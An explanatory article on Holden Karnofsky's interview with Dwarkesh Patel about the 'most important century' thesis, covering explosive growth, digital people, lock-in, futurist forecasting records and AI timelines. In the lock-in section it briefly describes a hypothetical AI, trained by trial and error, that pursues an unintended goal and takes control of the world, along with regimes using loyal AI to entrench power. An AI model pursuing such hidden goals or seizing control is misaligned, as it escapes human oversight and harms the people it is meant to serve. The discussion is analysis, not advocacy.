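# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the "most important century"

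## The interview and the thesis it defends

Holden Karnofsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel runs just under two hours and covers the idea that artificial intelligence could make the 21st century the most important in human history. Patel (2023) published it on 3 January 2023 as *Holden Karnofsky - Transformative AI & Most Important Century* on his podcast, then called The Lunar Society and later renamed the Dwarkesh Podcast. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. He had set out the idea in a series of blog posts in 2021, and Patel spent much of the interview looking for weaknesses in it. At the end, Patel said that preparing his objections had left him a little more convinced.

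### The speakers and the date

Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those that help people most per dollar, such as ones that hand out bed nets against malaria or treat children for intestinal parasites. Through GiveWell he met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted help giving away their fortune. That project became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky learned of the argument about AI through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and he told Patel that the idea was not his own at all.

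He also has family ties to the AI industry. His wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario both worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. By August 2025 Karnofsky worked there too. The podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* introduces him as a member of technical staff who helps design the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety rules for more capable models. At the time of the interview, Patel was just starting his career and said he would decide what to do with it in two or three months.

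In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Karnofsky explained why he wrote his blog, Cold Takes. Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions because of a belief that nobody had written down in one place. The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, so a sceptic had nothing to criticise. His staff then turned the main parts into technical reports, which he thought excellent but too dense for most readers and hard to fit together. He used the blog to try to put the whole argument where people could see it, starting with the roadmap in *"Most important century" series* (Karnofsky, 2021), posted on 30 June. He told Patel that the blog would also let people asking Open Philanthropy for money know what it believed, and that he knew of no better way to find out if he was wrong.

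The transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* has no recording date, but the two men most likely spoke between mid-September and early November 2022. Their remarks about the pace of AI, and about how much money effective altruists would have to spend, date from then. Karnofsky calls his own post *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022), from 30 June, recent, and says he has not yet read a newer post on the same subject by the writer Dan Luu. Linch (2022) shared a link to Luu's post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 September. Karnofsky's examples of startling AI are GPT-3 and Minerva, a Google model that solved difficult mathematics problems about half the time, and neither man mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. Karnofsky also names Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, alongside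 Moskovitz and Tuna as a billionaire interested in doing as much good as possible, which he is unlikely to have done after FTX went bankrupt on 11 November.

### From people and ideas to AI

The thesis starts from economic history. People have ideas, good ideas produce more resources, and for most of history more resources meant more people, who had more ideas. *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes illustrates this loop with a toy example. Eight people have eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. Together the ideas multiply it by about 25.6, so food for eight becomes food for 205, and the next round begins with 205 ideas. That round would produce enough food for a 39-digit number of people. The example shows how growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, though it isn't a realistic forecast.

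If the growth rate of output Y is proportional to Y itself, then dY/dt = aY², and the solution, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(aY₀). By contrast, output that grows at a fixed rate never becomes infinite in finite time. Karnofsky told Patel that the simplest projection from the economy's whole history has its growth rate reaching infinity this century.

He does not expect that by default, because the feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when people who grew richer stopped having more children. Demographers call this the demographic transition. In the toy example, the population would now stay at eight. Each round would bring eight new ideas and multiply the food by the same 25.6, so wealth would keep compounding, but at a constant rate.

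AI could repair the broken link. If machines can produce ideas, more resources buy more machines, which produce more ideas without the need for more children. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. In the interview he mostly speaks of transformative AI, which generally means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Here it means AI that can do all the key work humans do to advance science and technology. The result would be explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, far above today's few per cent a year. He compares it to thousands of years of change packed into a much shorter time. The word "all" matters because a single step that AI could not do or speed up might hold back everything else. Karnofsky considers this bottleneck objection the best criticism of his view.

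Karnofsky puts the chance that such AI arrives this century at "more than 50-50". That figure covers only the technology's arrival. Whether explosive growth would follow, and what sort of world would result, are separate questions with their own uncertainty. Patel also asked whether the strangeness of the present age was itself a reason to expect transformative AI. Karnofsky said no. His central claim is about AI, and he wrote the posts on how unusual recent centuries have been to answer people who find the idea too wild to consider.

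### Digital people

Karnofsky uses digital people to illustrate where explosive growth might lead. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines a computer simulation of a particular person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to events there just as the original would. Anyone with the file could copy such a person, or run them thousands of times faster than a biological human. An economy that now doubles every few decades might double every year or every month. A digital person unsure whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years, at high speed, and look at the results. Digital people could live without disease or hunger, but they could also be held captive, because whoever ran the server would have almost unlimited power over them.

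Karnofsky assumes that digital people would be conscious. He relies partly on an argument, adapted from the philosopher David Chalmers, that a person's experience would not fade if their neurons were replaced one by one with digital equivalents. Long (2022), in *Digital people*, contrasts this with Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemical and biological details are essential to what it does, so silicon could not simply take its place. The dispute matters more for the moral stakes than for the economics, because unconscious simulations that worked like people would still speed up research but could not suffer or flourish. The thesis does not depend on digital people in particular. Karnofsky expects much the same consequences from any technology that lets people duplicate minds and gives them extreme control over their surroundings.

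The last step of the thesis is that this century may be humanity's last chance to shape what follows. Karnofsky uses "most important" in two senses. In the more modest sense, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. For the stronger sense, which requires lock-in, *The Most Important Century* adds that whatever takes over will create highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

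### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a civilisation's basic arrangements, such as who holds power or which religion or ideology dominates, stop changing for a very long time. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky (2021) lists lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged for ever, and Karnofsky lists what stopped them. Rulers die, and much changes under their successors. New generations bring different values. No government can watch everything in its territory, and bad weather or a shortage can disrupt any of them. Most modern governments also do not want to keep society as it is, because they answer to voters who expect improvement. Technology could weaken each of these obstacles. Medicine might end ageing, surveillance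 might become complete, and a society that had run out of ways to improve might prefer to stay as it was. Karnofsky added in the interview that new technology keeps unsettling the powerful, but that at some level of development there may be little left to discover.

Digital people would make this easiest, because a ruler who controlled the server could program a community to return to an earlier state whenever its leadership or religion was about to change. If the server were light-years from anyone else, nobody would be likely to interfere.

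The historical evidence for some of these factors is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), the fullest treatment of the subject, reports Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would not produce lock-in, which would depend on technology removing several sources of change together. The paper's evidence on invention is more favourable to Karnofsky, since farming encouraged hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

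Rival powers are harder to remove. A government with perfect control at home can still lose a war. Nazi Germany, which was supposed to last a thousand years, was defeated after twelve. The blog Overcoming Bias had raised this objection to Karnofsky's argument, and he accepted that technology seems less likely to end rivalry between powers. But he saw a few ways it could end. The first country to develop PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, even if it was only a few months ahead. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If rivalry did continue, he thought it might still have a predictable result, a galaxy full of the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings. He contrasted both outcomes with a world that stays open, perhaps because somebody deliberately kept it that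 way.

Karnofsky's best argument that lock-in would eventually happen is that a society would have to stay open in every generation to avoid it, because a single successful attempt at lock-in would be permanent. If the chance of lock-in is some fixed p per century, the chance of still being open after n centuries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. This assumes that p doesn't itself fall towards zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if the chance did become permanently tiny, something about the society would already have become stable.

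When Patel asked for the odds of lock-in given transformative AI, Karnofsky said "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that", and added that he was making up numbers. Multiplying those figures by his better-than-even chance of transformative AI would put the odds of lock-in at roughly one in eight to one in four, or somewhat higher. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, and the result is at least as uncertain as his guesses. Later work has developed the idea in more detail but has not produced a measured probability. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century. That estimate is also a personal judgement, and it concerns a different quantity.

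Karnofsky says the modest version of the thesis holds even if lock-in is impossible, because humans would still be handing the world over to something very unlike them and would still have only one chance to influence how. But the claim that human choices could have predictable effects for billions of years would no longer hold.

Patel then asked about AI alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. If it works by stopping systems from drifting away from human values, might it lock in worse values than people would have reached later? Karnofsky replied that he mostly thinks of alignment as avoiding an accident. Developers train AI by trial and error, encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and they might unknowingly produce a system that tries to get as much money as possible into one bank account. If misaligned systems like this, with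 goals their designers did not intend, became more powerful than people and took control of the world (an AI takeover), their accidental goals would be a form of lock-in too. He granted that humans could also use well-behaved AI to lock in bad futures on purpose.

That is a good reason to prefer aligned AI to misaligned AI, but it doesn't address much of Patel's worry. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that alignment helps make deliberate lock-in possible. An institution could store its founding values in AI minds, keep many copies to guard against errors, and occasionally restart an original version to check that its successors had not drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could ensure the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones. A milder form of lock-in might not need a dictator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026)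 uses a mathematical model of users and AI systems influencing one another. It finds that values set by the developer pull subcultures towards a common centre even when the users have little influence on each other, though nobody has shown this happening in a real population.

Karnofsky regards lock-in as mostly bad. But he told Patel that people might want to permanently lock in a rule that no one person can hold all the power, because that would prevent worse kinds of lock-in.

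The rest of the interview applies the thesis to three topics: how Karnofsky has reversed his view since 2014 on whether anyone can usefully act on the far future, his forecast of transformative AI, and his strategy against AI takeover, including a disputed $30 million grant to OpenAI.

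## What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Early in the interview, Patel read Karnofsky something Karnofsky had written in 2014. In it, Karnofsky said he had studied the situation in Africa and could see how to do a lot of good there, but he could see no path "that I feel good about" for the far future. Patel asked how he had moved from that view to the most important century.

Karnofsky's views changed less than the quotation suggests, and most of the change had happened by 2016. The quotation comes from an email exchange he had with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were then the director and a research fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI works on keeping very powerful AI from acting against human interests. Muehlhauser (2014) announced the edited text on 21 February in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*.

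In the full text by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014), Karnofsky says he values future people as much as present ones, though he is unsure whether creating a person is worth as much as saving one. But he had no idea how likely humanity was to settle the stars, and he was unwilling to call the chance tiny or large. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping Africa as much as possible, Karnofsky would tell him to spend it working as a dentist. Likewise, he thought someone who understands global health but not the far future should give to global health until they know more.

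Patel also read out a line asking whether even "the upper crust of humanity" had a record of working out such things. The line came from Muehlhauser's list of quick tests that an outsider might apply to MIRI, but Karnofsky did hold a similar view. At a January 2014 meeting, which MIRI published as *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he said, "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad." He also said at the meeting that existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, were a great opportunity for donors and had far too little funding.

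### From 2010 to 2016

Karnofsky already thought AI was important in 2010, when he wrote in a post for GiveWell that he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in it and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he doubted that giving money to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, would help.

Karnofsky gave his reasons at length in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only displays them and doesn't act to achieve a goal. If powerful AI could work like that, many of the institute's fears might not apply. He also thought the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and he rejected the argument that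 even a tiny chance of saving the world would make it the best charity. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them in writing.

In September 2016, Karnofsky explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has experts. Since AI experts did not endorse MIRI, he reasoned that they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to make. He guessed that these counterarguments involved tools and agents.

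After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met people who worked in AI and found that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case much like MIRI's. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments, and he decided that no academic field was responsible for the question.

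The second reason he gave for changing his mind was advances in AI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also came to think that people might be unable to understand how either worked internally.

He gave Patel a simpler explanation, which didn't mention the missing experts. "Probably more than half" of the change came from continuing to study the risks and the work that might reduce them, and close to half came from the progress of deep learning since 2014. The two accounts are compatible, since talking to AI researchers was part of his studying. But the earlier one is more specific and closer to the events, so it is probably the better guide to what first moved him. It also shows that his evidence was limited, because if AI researchers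 had hardly thought about the danger, their lack of good counterarguments showed that the subject was neglected but was not much evidence that the danger was large.

Karnofsky also thought a less flattering cause, his changing social circle, had played a minor part in changing his mind. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and had many friends among effective altruists. He added that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones. He still endorsed most of what he had said in the 2014 emails about giving to proven charities.

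Karnofsky's view of giving to Africa changed more than he told Patel. In 2014 he said it "doesn't seem crazy" that such giving was the best way to help the far future. In the interview he said that nothing could erase the good of a healthier life, but he expected the effects on the future mostly to disappear once transformative AI arrived.

### How well people predict the future

Karnofsky's clearest concession in the interview is that he had exaggerated how hopeless long-range prediction is. He said that in 2014 he would have claimed that nobody had ever made smart statements about the world several decades ahead, or about how to prepare for it, but that he no longer believed this. The admission wasn't new, since the longer 2016 document already credits past futurists with some accuracy, though it describes their forecasts as far from "overwhelmingly or even mostly correct".

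His main evidence in 2022 was *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warned against picking people who were famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose the novelists Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, who were known for their stories rather than their forecasts. He hired a research firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions in their non-fiction. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of that non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous/near miss. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The results below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

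| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the unclear ones | Share correct, counting the unclear ones as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first set of percentages. Such figures mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were, so Arb also rated difficulty from one to five. Among predictions rated four or five, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

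Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's predictions were impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argued that these were casual remarks by novelists, whereas his colleagues had spent thousands of hours on forecasts of AI and had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, and that the thesis would deserve attention even if their forecasts were only as good as Asimov's. He told Patel that his job was to find ten things to try and accept that nine might fail embarrassingly, because one big success could make up for the rest. This argument for acting on uncertain forecasts is good only if none of the failures makes matters worse.

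The track record of professional futurists supports him less. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) found that about 45% of the forecasts in a famous 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came true, though Muehlhauser read the two men as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. Karnofsky answered that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right.

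Dan Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and reached a much harsher verdict. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil as 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku as 3% and Patrick Dixon as 10%. Most of the others' predictions were too vague or too far ahead to score. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, which Luu attributed to deep knowledge of his field. But Luu had picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and warned that this could bias the comparison.

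Luu also accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Karnofsky had left near misses out of his percentages instead of counting them as misses. Arb had marked as correct some passages that predicted nothing, including one that only asked questions about computers in professional sport. Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based partly on a study of 105 predictions in which volunteers seemed to rate 12% as true. That figure pooled all the votes, although different volunteers had skipped different questions. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105 were rated true.

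The criticism is strongest on Kurzweil. It weakens the main result less, because Luu accepts that the three novelists still score well above the futurists he assessed when near misses count against them. The last column of the table is harsher than Luu's method because it also counts ambiguous cases as wrong, and Asimov and Clarke still get more than a third right. So Karnofsky can fairly say that long-range prediction is not hopeless. But he had not read Luu's post before the interview, so he had not tested his verdict of "fine" against the best criticism of it.

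Arb's figures contain another problem for Karnofsky, who needs both a forecast that AI will arrive and a reason to think that something done today will make the result better. The three writers together got 51% of their clear predictions right when they were predicting only what technology could do, but 35% when they were predicting how it would interact with the economy or culture. *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on a wider reading of old predictions, gives the similar impression that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will be technically possible, often too early on dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences.

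### The Industrial Revolution as a test

Patel asked whether somebody who saw the Industrial Revolution coming could have done anything useful about it. Karnofsky said the answer was unclear, but probably not "nothing". In a post he had never published, he imagined someone who expected industry to make one country unusually powerful and so tried to spread respect for individual rights there. Enlightenment philosophers did work on such questions, including what governments owe their citizens and when citizens may overthrow them. He said this work must have looked esoteric compared with helping the poor, but Britain became very influential and the ideas spread with its influence. He thought research on AI alignment might look similar in retrospect.

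Patel replied that the people who worked on rights were not expecting an industrial revolution. He said that somebody who saw it coming might have drawn harmful conclusions, and gave Karl Marx as an example. Marx is an imperfect example because he wrote when factories had already transformed Britain, but he did study industry closely and try to work out where it was leading. If Patel is right that Marx's ideas did harm, understanding a transformation does not ensure that a person will improve it.

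Karnofsky didn't dispute the history, and said he was not highly confident. He said John Locke, the English philosopher of government and rights, had presumably done his work because it was worth doing at any time. He thought the same was true of making AI behave as intended, and that living at a crucial moment made such work more valuable.

That is a sensible defence of alignment research, but it means the example no longer shows most of what it was supposed to. Locke did not need a forecast, so his case fits Karnofsky's remark to MIRI in January 2014 that people had got this far by doing good things "without visualizing where they're going".

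### A short list of causes

Karnofsky still applies most of his old scepticism to everything except AI and a few other dangers. Patel asked for his biggest disagreement with William MacAskill, a philosopher whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argues for giving great weight to the long-term future. Karnofsky liked the book but described himself as much pickier. He said anyone who wants to improve the long-run future should start by assuming that almost nothing they can do will make sense, and that he would not believe in most items on a list of ways to make the next million years go well.

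Karnofsky gave economic stagnation as an example. MacAskill treats it as a danger, which suggests speeding up innovation, but other parts of his book suggest humanity should not gain great power before it is wise enough to use it. Karnofsky did not know which of the two to worry about. AI passed his test because it would change so much, looked likely to come soon, and carried some risks that people could already work on. He compared the situation to a ship in a storm approaching a large, blurred shape. The crew should steer away from it, not plan how to tame a tiger that might live there.

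When transformative AI will arrive matters a great deal to Karnofsky. He told Patel that if it were 500 years off, he would be inclined to ignore it and try to make the world generally better and wiser.

### Acting on a high-stakes belief

Patel pointed out that people throughout history have believed they were living at an especially important time. Karnofsky doubted this was very common, but agreed that most people who thought so had been fooling themselves and that he might be too. He then asked what rule everyone with this belief should follow, given that a few of them would be right. Those few would fail to act when it mattered most if everyone dismissed the belief, but the deluded majority could do a lot of harm if everyone took themselves completely seriously. He proposed that people act on the belief but keep to ordinary ethical standards, which means not lying or breaking the law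 for the cause.

Patel asked what Karnofsky would do if breaking a law would improve the odds for humanity. Karnofsky said he had not yet faced such a choice, and that he did not currently have enough information and confidence to justify breaking the law. His rule rests partly on doubts about his own judgement, so it is not absolute and would be weakest for someone without those doubts.

He connected the rule to Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. Suppose a person is unsure whether to maximise total pleasure, minimise suffering, or act honestly whatever the result. Assigning each view a probability and maximising the expected value could let a view that implies enormous stakes outweigh all the others. Karnofsky instead imagines the views as friends inside his head trying to reach a deal. He looks for actions that are excellent according to one view and "not too bad" according to the rest.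 Work on AI risk suits him because it would be very valuable if his thesis were true and no catastrophe if it were false.

Karnofsky was similarly cautious about utilitarianism, the view, common among effective altruists, that people should seek the greatest good for the greatest number. He had recently written that effective altruists tend to have unusually high integrity, but more in spite of utilitarianism than because of it. He suggested to Patel that people who try hard to live by their beliefs may be drawn both to honesty and to tidy moral theories.

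His blog series on "future-proof ethics" had presented such a theory sympathetically. It looked for moral principles that a wiser person would not look back on with horror, and settled on three: apply general rules consistently, seek the greatest good for the greatest number, and count every being that can feel pleasure or pain. Patel objected that Karnofsky didn't expect society to improve morally by default, so the series might be better named "future Holden-proof ethics". Karnofsky said that was possible, and that he'd explained the idea badly. He had also meant to argue against the theory later but hadn't. He now thought the third principle, which Patel found reasonable, might be the weakest, but said he hadn't thought about it enough to be convincing.

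Karnofsky conceded less about the main thesis. When Patel asked whether feedback on the blog had changed his mind about anything important, he said that public criticism had led to much of what he wrote about the thesis's weak points, such as lock-in and the bottleneck objection. Patel observed that none of this seemed to have changed his view much. Karnofsky agreed that he had found no criticism strong enough to make him drop the thesis, and said that some readers had instead complained that he should be planning for transformative AI much sooner than the series implied.

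## Objections to the forecast, and the evidence since

Karnofsky's posts arguing that the present is unusual address a doubt he once had. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2014 he had no specific objection to the claims about AI or economics, but found it suspicious that anyone would happen to live in the most important century. If the present is very unusual even without AI, he needs less evidence about AI to make his case.

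### How long growth can continue

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky (2021) starts from growth of about 2% a year, his estimate for the richest economies. At that rate an economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's world economy. People couldn't get more atoms from other galaxies, because even light would take more than 8,200 years to reach one.

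Patel asked what would happen if growth slowed to 0.5% a year. At a growth rate g, the economy takes ln(3×10⁷⁰)/ln(1 + g) years to reach 3×10⁷⁰ times its starting size, or about 32,500 years at 0.5%.

| Growth per year | Years until the economy is 3×10⁷⁰ times as big |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8,200 |
| 0.5% | 32,500 |
| 0.1% | 162,000 |

Patel estimated that growth of 0.5% a year could last 25,000 years, which he thought was long enough to reach the next galaxy. Karnofsky doubted his numbers, but more time and more galaxies would not help much anyway, because a second galaxy as big as ours would only double the supply of atoms, and an economy growing at 0.5% doubles in 139 years. Karnofsky also replied that slower growth in future would make the present stand out more, since a couple of centuries at 2% would look very strange next to many thousands of years at 0.1%.

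Some readers objected that growth need not use more material, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky addressed this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted in the first post that technology might one day support several world economies per atom, but said this would change human life more than all of history so far. Others said the question could wait a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky explains that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom today's growth has only just begun.

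That is a fair reason to call the age unusual, but it can't be used to predict the next 80 years. Growth could fade slowly over millennia, end in a catastrophe, or speed up until it reaches the limit. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit within about 250 years.

### From one century in 80 to the most important

Growth at today's rate can last only about 82 more centuries, so Karnofsky concludes that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. He told Patel that this starting point makes the thesis much less wild. One in 80 is already more than 1%, so it shouldn't take a huge amount of evidence to raise the chance that this is the most important century to 10, 20 or 30%.

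By Bayes' rule, to get from a chance of one in 80 (odds of 1 to 79) to a chance of 20% (odds of 1 to 4), Karnofsky needs evidence that is about 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who started from one century in a million would need evidence that is about 250,000 times more likely if the claim is true.

The argument assumes that the most important century must be a fast-growing one, which may be false. Economies grew extremely slowly when people began to farm, yet all later civilisation depended on farming. A future society might also choose its permanent form, the lock-in that Karnofsky worries about, long after growth had stopped. If there is only an even chance that the most important century is among the 80 fast-growing ones, the starting probability for this century falls to one in 160, and the evidence has to be about 40 times likelier if this is the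 most important century than if it isn't. The argument is then weaker but still has some force.

Patel's objection that many generations have thought their own time special also applies here. People have that feeling in ordinary centuries, so having it now is hardly evidence. Growth statistics are better evidence, but Karnofsky has already used them to get to one in 80 and can't count them again, so the remaining evidence has to come from AI.

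### When transformative AI might arrive

Karnofsky told Patel that his forecast has four inputs. The first is a comparison of today's AI systems with those of 10 and 50 years ago, from which he finds it plausible that their successors will soon do all the key work of science. The second is surveys of AI researchers. The other two are reports by Open Philanthropy staff. One, on "semi-informative priors", bases its forecast only on how long people have tried to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computation they have used, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. The other, on "biological anchors", compares the computation AI needs with estimates for the human brain. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives his probabilities.

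| Source of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The semi-informative estimate is far below the others. Karnofsky uses it mainly to answer people who think the burden of proof is very high, since it shows that most of the effort ever put into AI is recent. His claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century therefore depends on the other inputs. One of these, the survey, is shaky because researchers who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates, and Karnofsky suspects that they had not thought hard about it.

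Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the report on biological anchors in 2020. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Some started from the size of the human brain, and one from all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution. She weighted the guesses and estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, based on how fast chips were getting cheaper, budgets were growing and algorithms were becoming more efficient.

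Patel doubted a method with eight steps and many highly uncertain inputs, because it might be missing a ninth step that nobody had noticed. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether anyone had ever used a biological calculation to predict correctly when a new AI capability would arrive. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) calls the method "the trick that never works". It opens with an imaginary argument between Yudkowsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projects human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make such calculations irrelevant. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) objects that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra did not make.

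In the interview, Karnofsky said hardly anyone had tried to make such predictions, so a lack of successes proved little. He thought Moravec had predicted human-level AI for around 2020. If it came by 2030, as he said Yudkowsky might believe, people would remember Moravec's prediction as the greatest technology prediction ever. But Moravec's 1988 book puts human equivalence 40 years ahead, in 2028. A prediction that people date to 2010, 2020 and 2028 can't settle whether the method works. Karnofsky's better point was that deep learning began to succeed when AI systems reached roughly the size of insect brains, although he warned that such comparisons might be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

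The method has since held up better than its headline date. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was right to expect more computation to drive progress, and that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, an estimate based mainly on one paper about image recognition. They improved by about 200% a year. She had written that she spent the least time on this part. She also did not allow for companies training their models for longer, which is the kind of missing step Patel feared.

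Together these errors meant that effective computation, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, a trillionfold increase takes 12 years rather than 22.

Forecasters have moved their dates earlier as a result. Cotra's first median was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to her model and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong, so far, to expect a new approach to upset the trends, but right that AI would probably come sooner than the 2050s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's programming,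 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities now look too cautious about AI's progress, but an automated coder falls far short of AI that can do all the key work of science and technology. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. By July 2026, the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours, and the length of task they could manage was doubling every four months. These tasks are well specified, and the 12-to-24-hour figure is the length at which models succeed half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at that level, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

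### The bottleneck objection

Karnofsky called the possibility that AI will never be able to complete some tasks the best criticism of his view. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what it takes to advance science and technology. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator. Even an AI that could do everything might have to wait for the results. He accepts that the remaining 1% could slow progress so much that his conclusions would not follow. He also accepts that the researchers in the surveys may have imagined AI that falls slightly short of full automation, which could make their dates misleading.

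Suppose research is a series of steps, and AI does a share p of the work k times faster. The whole then speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/k). If 95% of the work runs 100 times faster and 5% runs at its old speed, research goes about 17 times faster, which would fit a century of research into six years. With that 5% unchanged, even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 20 times. A bottleneck has to cover much more of the work to keep progress close to normal. If half the work stays at its old speed, research can go at most twice as fast.

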